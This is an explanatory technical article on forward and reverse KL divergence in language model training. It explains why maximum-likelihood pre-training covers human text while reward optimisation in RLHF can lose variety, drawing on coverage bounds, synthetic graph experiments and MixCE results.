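# Forward and reverse KL divergence in language model training: why pre-training covers human text and reward optimisation may not

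## The two directions of KL divergence and the two stages of training

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. Developers train large language models in stages, and a popular account matches each stage to a different direction of the divergence. On this account, a model that learns to predict human text has to cover the whole range of what people write. Later training for human approval penalises only outputs that people would not produce, so the model can leave out much of that range.

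*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities. If the three tokens of a short text have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the text has probability 0.02. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats.

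Human text can also be idealised as a distribution. H(x) is the probability that a text picked at random from human writing is x or, if there is a prompt, that a person answering it would write x. M(x) is the probability the model gives to the same text. Nobody knows H(x) for a text of any length, but developers have a very large number of samples from H.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and divergence

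The surprisal of a text is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a certain text has surprisal zero and a rare one has a high surprisal. The entropy of H is the average surprisal of human text under H itself. Writing it as S(H), to keep it apart from the distribution:

S(H) = −Σ H(x) log H(x)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A uniform choice among 256 values, the example in McAllester's *Some Information Theory* (2023), has an entropy of 8 bits, or about 5.5 nats.

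Cross-entropy keeps the average over human text but takes the surprisal from the model:

CE(H, M) = −Σ H(x) log M(x)

It can never be lower than the entropy. The gap between the two is the KL divergence of the model from human text, which is the forward KL:

D_KL(H||M) = CE(H, M) − S(H) = Σ H(x) log( H(x) / M(x) )

Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each next token in human text. Logarithms turn the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the next-token losses along a text add up to −log M(x). The average of this total over human text is the cross-entropy. The forward KL is the cross-entropy minus the entropy S(H), which does not depend on M, so a training step that lowers the cross-entropy by 0.1 nats also lowers the forward KL by 0.1 nats. Statisticians call this procedure maximum likelihood.

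Measured losses also split into a fixed part and a reducible part. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls with scale as a constant plus a power law. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the power-law term, which is the loss above that constant, as the forward KL. This assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the data exactly. They could estimate the constant for images and video but not for language. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimated the constant for language at about 0.317 nats per byte on recent web text, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334.

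The reverse KL swaps the roles:

D_KL(M||H) = Σ M(x) log( M(x) / H(x) )

The average is now over the model's own outputs, and it measures how much more often the model produces each one than people do. This is also a cross-entropy minus an entropy, but the entropy is now that of M, which changes as the model trains.

Both directions are zero when M equals H and positive otherwise, so the choice of direction matters only for ranking imperfect models.

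### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose that when people answer a prompt, 50% write A, 30% write B, 20% write C, and nobody writes the nonsense string N. Two models answer the same prompt.

| | Human (H) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 |
| N (nonsense) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Forward KL | | 0.105 nats | infinite |
| Reverse KL | | infinite | 0.693 nats |

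Model 1 gives the human answers in the right proportions but puts a tenth of its probability on nonsense, N. Each of A, B and C has nine-tenths of its human probability, so the ratio inside the logarithm is always 1/0.9 and the forward divergence is log(1/0.9) = 0.105. N drops out of the forward sum because people never write it, so it raises the divergence only by taking probability away from the real answers. In the reverse sum, N has a weight of 0.10 and a ratio of 0.10 to zero, which makes the sum infinite.

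Model 2 always answers A. It gives probability 0 to B, which three people in ten write, and that is enough to make its forward KL infinite. Its reverse KL has a single term because A is the only answer it produces. Model 2 gives A with probability 1 and people give it with probability 0.5, so the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.693. B and C have zero weight in this sum, so omitting them affects it only by making A twice as frequent as it is among people.

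The infinities come from exact zeros, but real language models give every token some probability. If Model 2 gives A 98% and B and C 1% each, its forward KL is 1.28 nats and its reverse KL is 0.60. The disagreement is smaller, but the ranking has the same cause. Model 1 produces nonsense in 10% of its samples. Model 2 never does, but its samples also never show that B was a possible answer, or hardly ever do in the softened version.

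Statisticians call A, B and C modes, meaning distinct clusters of probable outputs. Model 1 covers all three, while Model 2 is an extreme case of mode collapse. The forward direction therefore tends to be mode covering and the reverse direction mode seeking. These are the usual labels, and Lambert also uses them in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback. The next section gives general bounds on how much probability a model can misplace at a given value of each divergence.

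### Who writes the text and who judges it

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a strong pre-trained model, gave the name and then continued with fragments about Florida's governor, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages of training, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped. Llama's rambling is not a malfunction, because web pages do ramble like that and a model needs to be able to do the same to have a low forward KL from web text.

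*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system in which the later stages of training took their familiar form. The team started with GPT-3, a pre-trained model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, with roughly 13,000 prompts in the training set, and the team trained GPT-3 on these answers with the ordinary next-token loss. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The human distribution is narrower than in pre-training because it consists of answers by hired labellers, but people still write the text and training still minimises a forward KL.

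Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and here the model starts to do the writing. For each prompt a labeller ranked between four and nine outputs, most of them from the fine-tuned model. Nine ranked outputs give 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse member. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r. For each pair the loss is

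−log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference in reward thus stands for the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. Equal rewards predict a coin flip, and a lead of 1 predicts that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

In the final stage the model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. For a given prompt the objective is to maximise

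(average of r(x) over outputs x from M) − β D_KL(M||M0)

The reference model, M0, is the model this stage starts from, here the fine-tuned one. The coefficient β sets how strongly moving away from it is penalised. Ziegler and colleagues had used the same penalty in 2019, in the first work to apply RLHF to language models, where labellers picked the best of four samples. They used it partly as an entropy bonus, which favours varied output, and partly to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style.

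Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to train a model whose continuations human judges preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, people write the text, so the average is over human text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text and people judge it, mostly through the reward model, so the average is over text sampled from M. Lambert says in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on the same subject, that the direction of the KL is "set by where the samples come from".

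There is a practical reason why pre-training uses forward KL and reinforcement learning uses reverse KL. To lower the forward KL, a developer needs human texts and the model's probability for each, and has both. To compute the reverse KL, the developer would need H(x) for each text the model writes, which a corpus does not provide. A blog post, *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025), includes a proof that forward KL is the only f-divergence that gradient descent can minimise from samples of the data alone. The f-divergences are a broad family that also includes total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence. In reinforcement learning, a reward model can score any text, but the developer has no ideal responses to sample from, so training uses the model's own outputs.

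The two stages sometimes overlap. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the standard InstructGPT models with reinforcement learning, they kept a share of the pre-training loss to repair drops in performance on public benchmarks. The full objective therefore included a forward term averaged over human text, as well as the reward and the reverse penalty.

### The claim and its missing step

The claim is that pre-training minimises D_KL(H||M), and so produces a model that covers human text, while training for approval minimises D_KL(M||H), and so may produce one that does not. The part about pre-training follows mathematically from the derivation above, and the asymmetry that the four answers illustrate is also mathematical. The part about approval also requires an assumption. M appears in front of the logarithm because the model supplies the samples, but H appears inside it only if approval measures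 how likely a person would be to write the output.

In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) stated the assumption openly four years before Ziegler and colleagues, for the narrower case of models meant only to produce realistic images or text. Huszár supposed that the quality an observer perceives in a sample depends on its surprisal under the observer's sense of what is natural, and that this sense matches the true distribution. Pleasing the observer then means minimising the average surprisal, −log H(x), over the model's outputs.

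Average surprisal to a human observer is only one part of the reverse KL. In the four-answer example, Model 2, which always says A, has an average surprisal of 0.693 nats. A perfect copy of H has 1.03, because it sometimes gives the less common answers. Judged on approval alone, Model 2 therefore beats a model that is indistinguishable from people. Huszár corrected this by adding a second term that rewards the entropy of M, which makes the quantity D_KL(M||H). Model 2 has no entropy and stays at 0.693, while the perfect copy drops to zero. The reverse KL therefore penalises variety much less than approval alone does.

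The early experiments suggest that the assumption does not describe actual raters very well. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to infer what the user intended and to consider truthfulness and possible harm. None of these criteria concerns how often people write something. In the summarisation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred the model's summaries even to the human-written reference summaries. That alone would not refute Huszár, since a very typical output can have a lower surprisal than the average human one. But the model's summaries consisted largely of whole sentences copied from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Such a check does not seem to be a judgement of what a person would have written.

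RLHF minimises a reverse KL in an exact sense, as Lambert and the 2025 blog post both show. The distribution on the right-hand side is a target built from M0 and the reward, not H, and a later section derives its form. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety to that target, whichever direction the KL takes. The equivalence holds only when training includes the KL penalty, and Lambert notes that several 2026 training recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty. Without it, human text enters the final stage only through the model's starting point and whatever the reward happens to favour.

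## What a small value of each divergence guarantees

The labels "mode covering" and "mode seeking" describe tendencies without quantifying them. But given the value of either divergence, we can calculate exactly how much human text a model could be leaving out and how much of its output could be text that nobody would write. One short calculation gives both answers, and they are less reassuring than the labels suggest.

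### Reducing a divergence to two outcomes

Take any set of texts E, such as all answers that recommend the same film, or all gibberish. People produce a text in E with probability h = H(E), and the model does so with probability m = M(E). To an observer who notes only whether each text belongs to E, both distributions are biased coins. The KL divergence between the coins is

d(h, m) = h log(h/m) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − m))

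Throwing away detail can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. This is the data-processing inequality, which appears in *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* as a fundamental property of divergences. Here it gives a lower bound in each direction:

D_KL(H||M) ≥ d(h, m)

D_KL(M||H) ≥ d(m, h)

For the KL divergence, the bound follows from the log-sum inequality. The forward KL terms for texts inside E add up to at least h log(h/m), and those for texts outside E add up to at least (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − m)), so the total is at least d(h, m). Equality holds when the model multiplies the human probability of every text inside E by one factor and of every text outside E by another. Such a model always exists in principle, so the divergence alone cannot give a stronger guarantee.

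When either divergence is very small, the direction hardly matters for common kinds of text. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the human probability H(E) and the model probability M(E) to at most the square root of half the divergence, in either direction. At 0.02 nats, the share of model answers of any given type is within 10 percentage points of the share among people. This guarantee is useful for an answer that half of people give but very weak for one that only 1% give.

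### The price of nonsense and the price of omission

A model that never produces some human mode has an infinite forward KL, like Model 2 in the four-answer example. For nonsense, let E be all the text that nobody would write. Then h is zero and d(h, m) reduces to −log(1 − m). If a share δ of a model's output is nonsense, its forward KL is at least −log(1 − δ), and it equals this bound if the rest of the output follows the human distribution exactly. The bound is 0.105 nats when a tenth of the output is nonsense, as with Model 1, 0.693 nats when half is, and 4.61 nats when 99% is.

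The last figure comes from an argument by van den Oord and Dambre that *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) applies to images. Mixing an excellent model with white noise, so that 99% of samples are noise, lowers the average log-likelihood of real images by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so a model could rank first by likelihood even if 99% of its samples were noise.

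For the reverse KL the two prices change places. Any output that is impossible under H makes the divergence infinite, while omission is cheap. Suppose the model keeps a set K of human texts in their original proportions and drops everything else. It has to scale up each kept text by 1/H(K), so

D_KL(M||H) = −log H(K)

Dropping half of what people write adds 0.693 nats to the reverse KL, dropping 90% adds 2.30, and dropping 99% adds 4.61. With a reverse KL of D nats, a share of up to 1 − e^(−D) of human output can therefore be missing from the model's. With a forward KL of D nats, the same share of the model's output can be nonsense. At 1 nat, that share is 63%.

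If a model omits some human answers and keeps the rest in proportion, the reverse KL depends only on the total probability of the omitted answers. For example, if half of all human answers to a question contain a spelling mistake, omitting them gives a reverse KL of 0.693 nats. Omitting every answer from one side of an evenly split political dispute gives the same value.

### Rare modes

In *MIXCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) call the forward KL "zero-avoiding" and the reverse KL "zero-forcing". But a language model never gives a token zero probability, because the softmax function that computes its token probabilities has only positive outputs. Its possible outputs therefore include every human text, along with all gibberish, however well it is trained. If there are any strings that people never write, every such model also has an infinite reverse KL from H. To get finite values in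 practice, Zhang and colleagues added 10^−30 to each human token probability before taking its logarithm, which gives a token with zero human probability a negative log probability of about 69 nats.

What matters, then, is how small a probability can get before the divergence registers it. Suppose 1% of human responses to a prompt belong to some mode, and the model produces that mode once in a million samples while keeping everything else in proportion. The forward KL is

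0.01 log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.082 nats

This is less than the forward KL added by making a tenth of the output nonsense. Yet the mode has practically disappeared for anyone using the model. A thousand human responses would almost certainly include it, while a thousand samples from the model would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Making the mode a thousand times rarer again would add only 0.07 nats, because the forward KL weights the logarithm by the mode's share of human text, here 1%.

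Solving the two-outcome bounds for m gives the lowest probability a model can assign to a mode at a given divergence.

| Mode's share of human text | Forward KL of 0.1 nats | Reverse KL of 0.1 nats | Forward KL of 1 nat | Reverse KL of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 3.5% | 0 |
| 10% | 1.7% | 0.09% | 0.0002% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.00002% | 0 | about 10^−46 | 0 |

If either divergence is 0.1 nats, a mode that makes up half of human text keeps at least 28% of the model's output. For a mode that makes up a tenth, the forward KL guarantees almost twenty times as much of the output as the reverse KL. For a mode that makes up a hundredth, the forward KL guarantees only one sample in six million. A small forward KL therefore protects common modes well, but the share it guarantees to rare ones, though above zero, is too small to be of practical use.

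The reverse KL has a similar weakness, since it rules out text that has zero probability under H but still lets the model produce very rare text often. Let E be something that people write once in a million responses, and let D_KL(M||H) be 2 nats. The model can then produce E in up to about 18% of its outputs, roughly 180,000 times as often as people do. If people write E once in a trillion responses, the limit only falls to about 8%, because the dominant term is m log(m/h) and the logarithm grows slowly as h shrinks. The same arithmetic applies to the penalty D_KL(M||M0) in RLHF, which limits departures from M0 but does not directly limit departures from H.

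Zhang and colleagues compared the two directions using a known distribution in place of human text. It was a random table in which each token's probability depends only on the previous token, with half of the entries in each row set to zero to forbid those transitions. They trained small neural networks on either the forward or the reverse KL. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the forward-trained model gave each forbidden transition an average probability of 0.00088. Across the 500 forbidden transitions in a row, that adds up to about 44% of the model's probability at each step, little better than the 50% of a uniform guess. The reverse-trained model's total was about 0.06%, but its average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true table, a symmetric measure that cannot exceed 0.693 nats, was 0.685, compared with 0.293 for the forward-trained model.

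A score that close to the maximum means that the reverse-trained model had hardly any overlap with the true distribution, as one would expect if it had settled on a few of the permitted tokens. The direction of the KL may not be the only reason. Both objectives have the same perfect solution, but with a vocabulary of 20, the forward-trained model nearly found it, scoring 0.0007, while the reverse-trained model scored 0.136. Training on the reverse KL required passing gradients through sampled tokens, which Zhang and colleagues did with an approximation, and that approximation probably caused some of the poor fit.

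### Per-token gaps and whole texts

Developers usually report losses per token or per byte, while the bounds above concern whole responses. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence over a text is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over preceding text drawn from the first distribution. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. At 10 nats, the forward bound allows 99.995% of the model's output to be nonsense, and the reverse bound allows the model to miss all but one in 22,000 human responses, weighted by probability.

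Suppose a model copies people perfectly except that at each step it assigns 1% of its probability to a token that nobody would write at that point. Its forward KL is −log 0.99 per token, almost exactly 0.01 nats, but its chance of writing 1,000 tokens without such an error is 0.99^1000, or one in 23,000. Now suppose a second model never writes an impossible token, but at each step omits the rarest 1% of what people would write next. Its reverse KL is also 0.01 nats per token. Every sentence it writes looks human, but it could have produced only one in 23,000 human texts of 1,000 tokens, because nearly every human text that long contains at least one of the omitted tokens.

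Nobody knows the entropy of human text precisely enough to measure a model's forward KL and rule such cases out. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a range for the entropy that is 0.074 nats per byte wide, or almost 300 nats over a text of 4,000 bytes. The forward KL of a model that outputs noise 99% of the time is only 4.61 nats higher than that of a perfect model.

### The coverage profile

On these figures a good pre-training loss guarantees very little about whole responses, and yet pre-trained models do make good starting points for later training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer an explanation. They replace the average log ratio with a count of how often the ratio is bad. Their coverage profile, in the notation used here, is

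Cov_N(H||M) = the probability, for a text x drawn from H, that H(x)/M(x) ≥ N

The coverage profile at N is the share of human text to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage. In the example where the model cuts a 1% mode to one in a million, H(x)/M(x) is 10,000 for that mode, so the profile is 0.01 for every N up to 10,000 and zero for larger N. The forward KL is the mean of log(H(x)/M(x)) over human text, while the coverage profile describes the whole distribution of that quantity, including the tail.

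Other researchers use "coverage" differently. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer. It uses "coverage" to mean pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This measures success on a task, so higher is better.

In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model makes a good response N times too rare, finding it takes about N times as many draws. Chen and colleagues make this precise with two results. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and Cov_100 is 0.05, best-of-N with about 920 samples per prompt falls short of the average reward of text drawn from H by at most 0.06. Conversely, for any model and any N, best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N on some task. Good coverage is therefore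 sufficient for best-of-N to work on every task, and necessary for any guarantee that holds on every task.

The guarantee also depends on what fraction of human responses to a prompt are correct. If only a tenth are, the guarantee weakens by a factor of ten, and if none are, covering H does not help.

### Why cross-entropy predicts later success poorly

A low forward KL does imply good coverage, but the implication is weak. For N larger than e, Chen and colleagues show that

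Cov_N(H||M) ≤ D_KL(H||M) / (log N − 1)

They also use a pair of models of the same form as the 1% example to show that this inequality cannot be improved much in general. In the 1% example, the right-hand side at N = 10,000 is 0.082/8.21 ≈ 0.010, almost exactly the true value.

The bound becomes useless for long texts because the forward KL can grow in proportion to text length. If the forward KL is 10 nats, the bound guarantees that Cov_N is at most 0.1 only when log N is at least 101, which means about 10^44 samples. Chen and colleagues prove that this growth can occur even for a family of models with a single adjustable parameter. For any method of choosing a model from the family after seeing n examples, there is a case in which the forward KL is at least T/(4n) with probability at least a quarter, where T is the length of the text.

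Because cross-entropy is an average, it can also fall when a model improves slightly on common text but gets much worse on rare text.

### What next-token training guarantees

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* bounds coverage directly, without going through the KL. It assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces H exactly, and that training finds the setting with the highest likelihood on n examples. The failure of coverage, Cov_N, is then at most a constant times

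(fine term)/log N + (coarse term)

Both terms measure how many meaningfully different models the family contains, relative to n. The fine term counts two models as different if their log probabilities differ even slightly, and the coarse term only if they differ by something like log N. Unlike the corresponding guarantee for the KL, neither term has to be multiplied by the length of the text or by the worst ratio H(x)/M(x). For a family with d parameters, Cov_N shrinks roughly like d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

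In the simplest case, there are two possible responses, and people give one of them once in 1,000 times. With 1,000 training examples, there is a 37% chance that the rare response never appears. Maximum likelihood then gives it probability zero, and the forward KL is infinite. The coverage profile is only 0.001, the share of human responses that the model misses. Chen and colleagues call this problem missing mass. A model may be arbitrarily wrong about responses that are absent from its training data. The forward KL depends on how wrong the model is, while the coverage profile depends only on how often people give those responses.

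The proof of the general theorem relies on the logarithm in the loss. If a model gives a training example at most 1/N of the probability that H gives it, the model's loss on that example is at least log N nats higher than H's. Training selects the model with the highest likelihood in the family, and H is in the family, so the selected model's total loss on the training data is no higher than H's. The selected model could offset large losses on a few examples by overfitting others, but the richness of the family limits how much it can gain this way. It can therefore underestimate the probability of only a small share of the data by a factor of N or more, and the larger N is, the smaller that share has to be.

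This is the best available argument that pre-training covers human text in a useful sense, and it is stronger than noting that the forward KL punishes zeros. But it assumes that training finds the exact maximum of the likelihood, whereas developers take many small gradient steps, usually passing over the data about once. Chen and colleagues analysed this procedure for a simplified model that is linear in fixed features, and found that the dependence on length returns. With plain gradient descent, Cov_N can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Normalising the size of each gradient step removes the problem in their analysis. They think that Adam, the optimiser they used in their experiments, may have a similar benefit, but they have not proved it.

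The other assumption is that the model can represent H exactly. If it can't, the bound on coverage may again depend on how close the family's best model can get to H in forward KL. Chen and colleagues prove a better result for convex families of models, but neural networks do not generally form convex families.

### The graph experiments

Chen and colleagues tested both of their main points on small transformers that learned to find paths through graphs. The nodes form layers, some are dead ends, and the model must output a path from a source to a target. The training paths follow a rule that the model must infer, so a valid path can still be wrong. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they knew the data distribution and could compute the true KL and coverage.

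In the first experiment, each graph had eight intermediate layers and four valid paths. In 90% of the graphs the correct path followed one parity rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but only through a calculation that was too hard for the model to learn in the time available. After pre-training on a broader mixture, the model trained on this data for 50,000 steps. The forward KL fell throughout, but the coverage profile improved only until partway through, then got worse as the model moved towards the more common rule.

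An idealised version of the task shows why. Suppose the model has narrowed each graph down to two paths, one for each rule, but has no information about which rule applies. The forward KL is lowest, at 0.33 nats, if the model matches the data and gives the majority path 90% probability. An even split has a forward KL of 0.69 nats. But on a tenth of the graphs, the 90–10 model gives the correct path only a tenth of its true probability, while the even split gives it half on every graph. With four attempts per graph, the two models find the correct path at least once about equally often, on 93.4% and 93.8% of graphs. With twelve attempts, the 90–10 model finds it on 97.2% of graphs and the even split on 99.98%, despite the even split's higher forward KL.

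The measured results have the same pattern. KL and coverage predicted success about equally well for small numbers of attempts, and coverage did better for larger ones. The differences were modest. In Chen and colleagues' plots (ICLR 2026), success rates across checkpoints range from roughly 0.8 to 1 with four attempts and from roughly 0.96 to 1 with twelve.

A developer with real text cannot compute the coverage profile to choose among checkpoints, because H(x) is unknown. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares the checkpoints with each other instead of with H. For each checkpoint, one takes every other checkpoint in turn and counts the validation examples to which that other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. The tournament selects the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this picked checkpoints with a higher success rate than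 the one with the lowest KL.

The second experiment varied the length, with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Easy graphs with one valid path made up 94% of the data. Another 5% followed a rule that the model could not learn from the 512,000 examples it had, and the last 1% contained random choices among 16 paths. By the end of training, the forward KL was proportional to the length, while Cov_16 was about the same at all three lengths. The unlearnable graphs account for the difference. They have 16 valid paths at the shortest length and 4,096 at the longest, so a model that guesses evenly among them loses 2.8 nats per graph at the shortest length and 8.3 at the longest. Cov_16 counts each of these graphs as one miss at any length.

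Chen and colleagues designed both synthetic tasks to bring out these effects, so the tasks show that KL does not always track coverage, but not how often this happens with human language. The coverage profile also compares probabilities of exact strings, so a model that gives every human answer in slightly different words could score badly on it. This problem mostly doesn't arise with the graphs. For reasoning tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing only the probabilities of final answers. They leave a measure based on meaning to future work.

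## The view that the direction of the divergence explains the loss of coverage

The most direct explanation for lost variety is that reward training averages over the model's own outputs, so an answer the model never gives contributes nothing. Huszár made a careful version of this argument in a 2015 paper, involving two objectives, approval alone and the reverse KL, which lose variety under different conditions.

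### Approval as log probability

Huszár modelled the way researchers judged image and text models, which was to draw samples and look at them. If observers judge a sample by its surprisal and know the true distribution, the quality of a sample x is log H(x), and training for approval maximises

Σ M(x) log H(x)

This is minus the cross-entropy with the two distributions swapped, or the reverse cross-entropy CE(M, H).

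Each log H(x) is fixed, so training can change only the weights M(x). A weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, so the best model puts all its weight on the most probable text, as Model 2 does in the four-answer example. The argument does not depend on the model's size or architecture, so a more capable network or better optimisation would only bring the model closer to always answering A.

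The most probable long text may be one that people almost never write. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Its surprisal is 51 nats, compared with about 67 for a typical sequence, yet it occurs only about once in 10^22 attempts. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues point out that greedy and beam search, two methods that look for high-probability text from a language model, often get stuck in repetition loops. Judges do not approve of these loops, so approval cannot equal log probability for the most probable texts.

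With Huszár's added entropy term, the objective becomes −D_KL(M||H), and the best possible model is H itself. This holds only when the entropy term has weight 1. With weight τ, the best model gives each text a probability proportional to H(x)^(1/τ). In the four-answer example, the ideal model with τ = 0.5 answers A, B and C 66%, 24% and 11% of the time, instead of 50%, 30% and 20%. With τ = 0.1, it answers A 99.4% of the time. Optimising for approval does not require τ to be 1. In RLHF, the KL penalty supplies an entropy term with weight β and also a pull towards M0, which changes the target, as explained in the next section.

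Training on approval alone therefore causes collapse even in a model that could reproduce H exactly. Minimising the reverse KL from H drops modes at the optimum only when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces H.

### One Gaussian fitted to two peaks

The usual illustration of misspecification fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* and the Princeton COS 597R course slides *lec9 Alignment* both use it. Suppose 60% of the human data comes from a Gaussian centred on −4 and 40% from one centred on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a single Gaussian with an adjustable mean and width.

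| | Best forward KL fit | Best reverse KL fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.8 | −4 |
| Standard deviation | 4.0 | 1 |
| Forward KL | 0.72 nats | 12.1 nats |
| Reverse KL | 2.1 nats | 0.51 nats |
| Samples between −2 and 2 (human data: 2%) | 37% | 2% |

The forward KL is lowest when the model has the same mean and variance as the data, which puts over a third of its samples in the gap between the peaks. The reverse KL is lowest when the model matches the larger peak almost exactly. The divergence is then −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats, because the model omits the other 40% of the data. Fitting the smaller peak instead would give −log 0.4, or 0.92 nats. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative adversarial networks, notes that both peaks are local minima of the reverse KL in examples like this. A model that started near the smaller peak could therefore stay there.

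The single Gaussian cannot cover the second peak without also putting probability in the gap, which makes the reverse KL large. Huszár states that the reverse KL leads a model to ignore a mode unless the model can cover it without adding probability where H has none. A mixture of two Gaussians can cover both peaks without filling the gap, and both divergences reach zero at the same parameter setting.

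Generative adversarial networks (GANs) provided an early test of whether the direction of the divergence was enough to explain mode collapse. In a GAN, a generator network produces samples and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from real data. GANs often generated only a few kinds of image, and some researchers attributed this to a divergence that resembles the reverse KL. The tutorial rejects this explanation because the reverse KL favours as many modes as the model can represent, and GANs produced fewer than that. It attributes the collapse to a defect in the training procedure instead. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (2016) attributes part of the collapse to the objective. It derives the divergence that corresponds to the generator loss used in practice and finds it even more mode-seeking than the reverse KL.

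### MixCE

In MixCE, Zhang and colleagues turned Huszár's argument into a training method for language models. Their hypothesis was that reverse cross-entropy resembles human evaluation, because evaluators also take text from the model and judge it by human standards. They acknowledged that a model could do well in such an evaluation by producing the same few good texts every time. Their loss therefore combines both cross-entropies:

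η CE(H, M) + (1 − η) CE(M, H)

With η = 1 this is ordinary maximum likelihood. They left out the entropy term that would complete the reverse KL because, they argued, the forward part already keeps the model broad. The forward part does prevent collapse, but the model that minimises this objective is no longer H. In the four-answer example with η = 0.5, the minimum is at about 65% A, 23% B and 12% C, so even a perfectly trained model would give the most common answer more often than H does.

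Besides the random tables, they tested known "human" distributions built by counting adjacent word pairs in 5,000 web texts. With a vocabulary of 20 tokens, the reverse-trained model's average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true table was 0.004, so it had lost almost nothing. With 1,000 tokens it was 0.330, compared with 0.081 for forward training, 0.075 for a mixture of the two KLs and 0.074 for the exact MixCE loss. The small-vocabulary result is consistent with the idea that reverse KL drops modes only when the model cannot fit the distribution, but the approximate gradients may also have become less reliable as the vocabulary grew.

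On real text nobody knows H(x), so Zhang and colleagues had to approximate the reverse part. They replaced log H(x) with H(x), treated it as a reward, and rewrote the resulting gradient as an average over human text. After one more approximation, the method amounts to ordinary next-token training in which each human token has the weight

η + (1 − η) M(token)

With η = 0.1, a token has a weight of 0.55 if the model already gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if the model gives it 0.01. The model therefore learns more from human tokens to which it already gives a high probability. But it never trains on its own samples, and no judge scores them, so the experiments on real text are only a loose test of Huszár's objective.

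They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on Wikipedia articles, web pages and stories from a Reddit forum. The largest model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 18.2 after maximum likelihood and 23.4 after MixCE. Perplexity is the exponential of the per-token cross-entropy, so the forward KL was about 0.25 nats per token higher after MixCE. The model's samples were nevertheless more like human text by Mauve, a measure of similarity with a maximum of 1, scoring 0.95 after MixCE and 0.75 after maximum likelihood.

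Human judges also preferred the MixCE samples in two of the three domains. For each domain, Zhang and colleagues collected 315 judgements of paired outputs from the largest model. On Wikipedia text, 135 judgements favoured MixCE, 85 favoured maximum likelihood and 95 were ties. On web text, the counts were 139, 79 and 97. On stories, they were 111, 119 and 85, so neither was clearly preferred.

These results support the part of Huszár's argument about quality. Judges liked text from a model that was worse at predicting what people write, so a lower forward KL does not guarantee that people will like the text more. The results are weaker evidence about the direction of the divergence, because a simple change to sampling had almost the same effect. Top-p sampling discards the least probable tokens at each step and samples from the rest, which together make up a share p of the probability. With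 p tuned to 0.87, the large maximum-likelihood model scored 0.96 on Mauve for Wikipedia text, and the MixCE model, with its own tuned p of 0.99, scored 0.97. So most of MixCE's benefit probably came from removing the improbable tokens that forward training leaves in the distribution.

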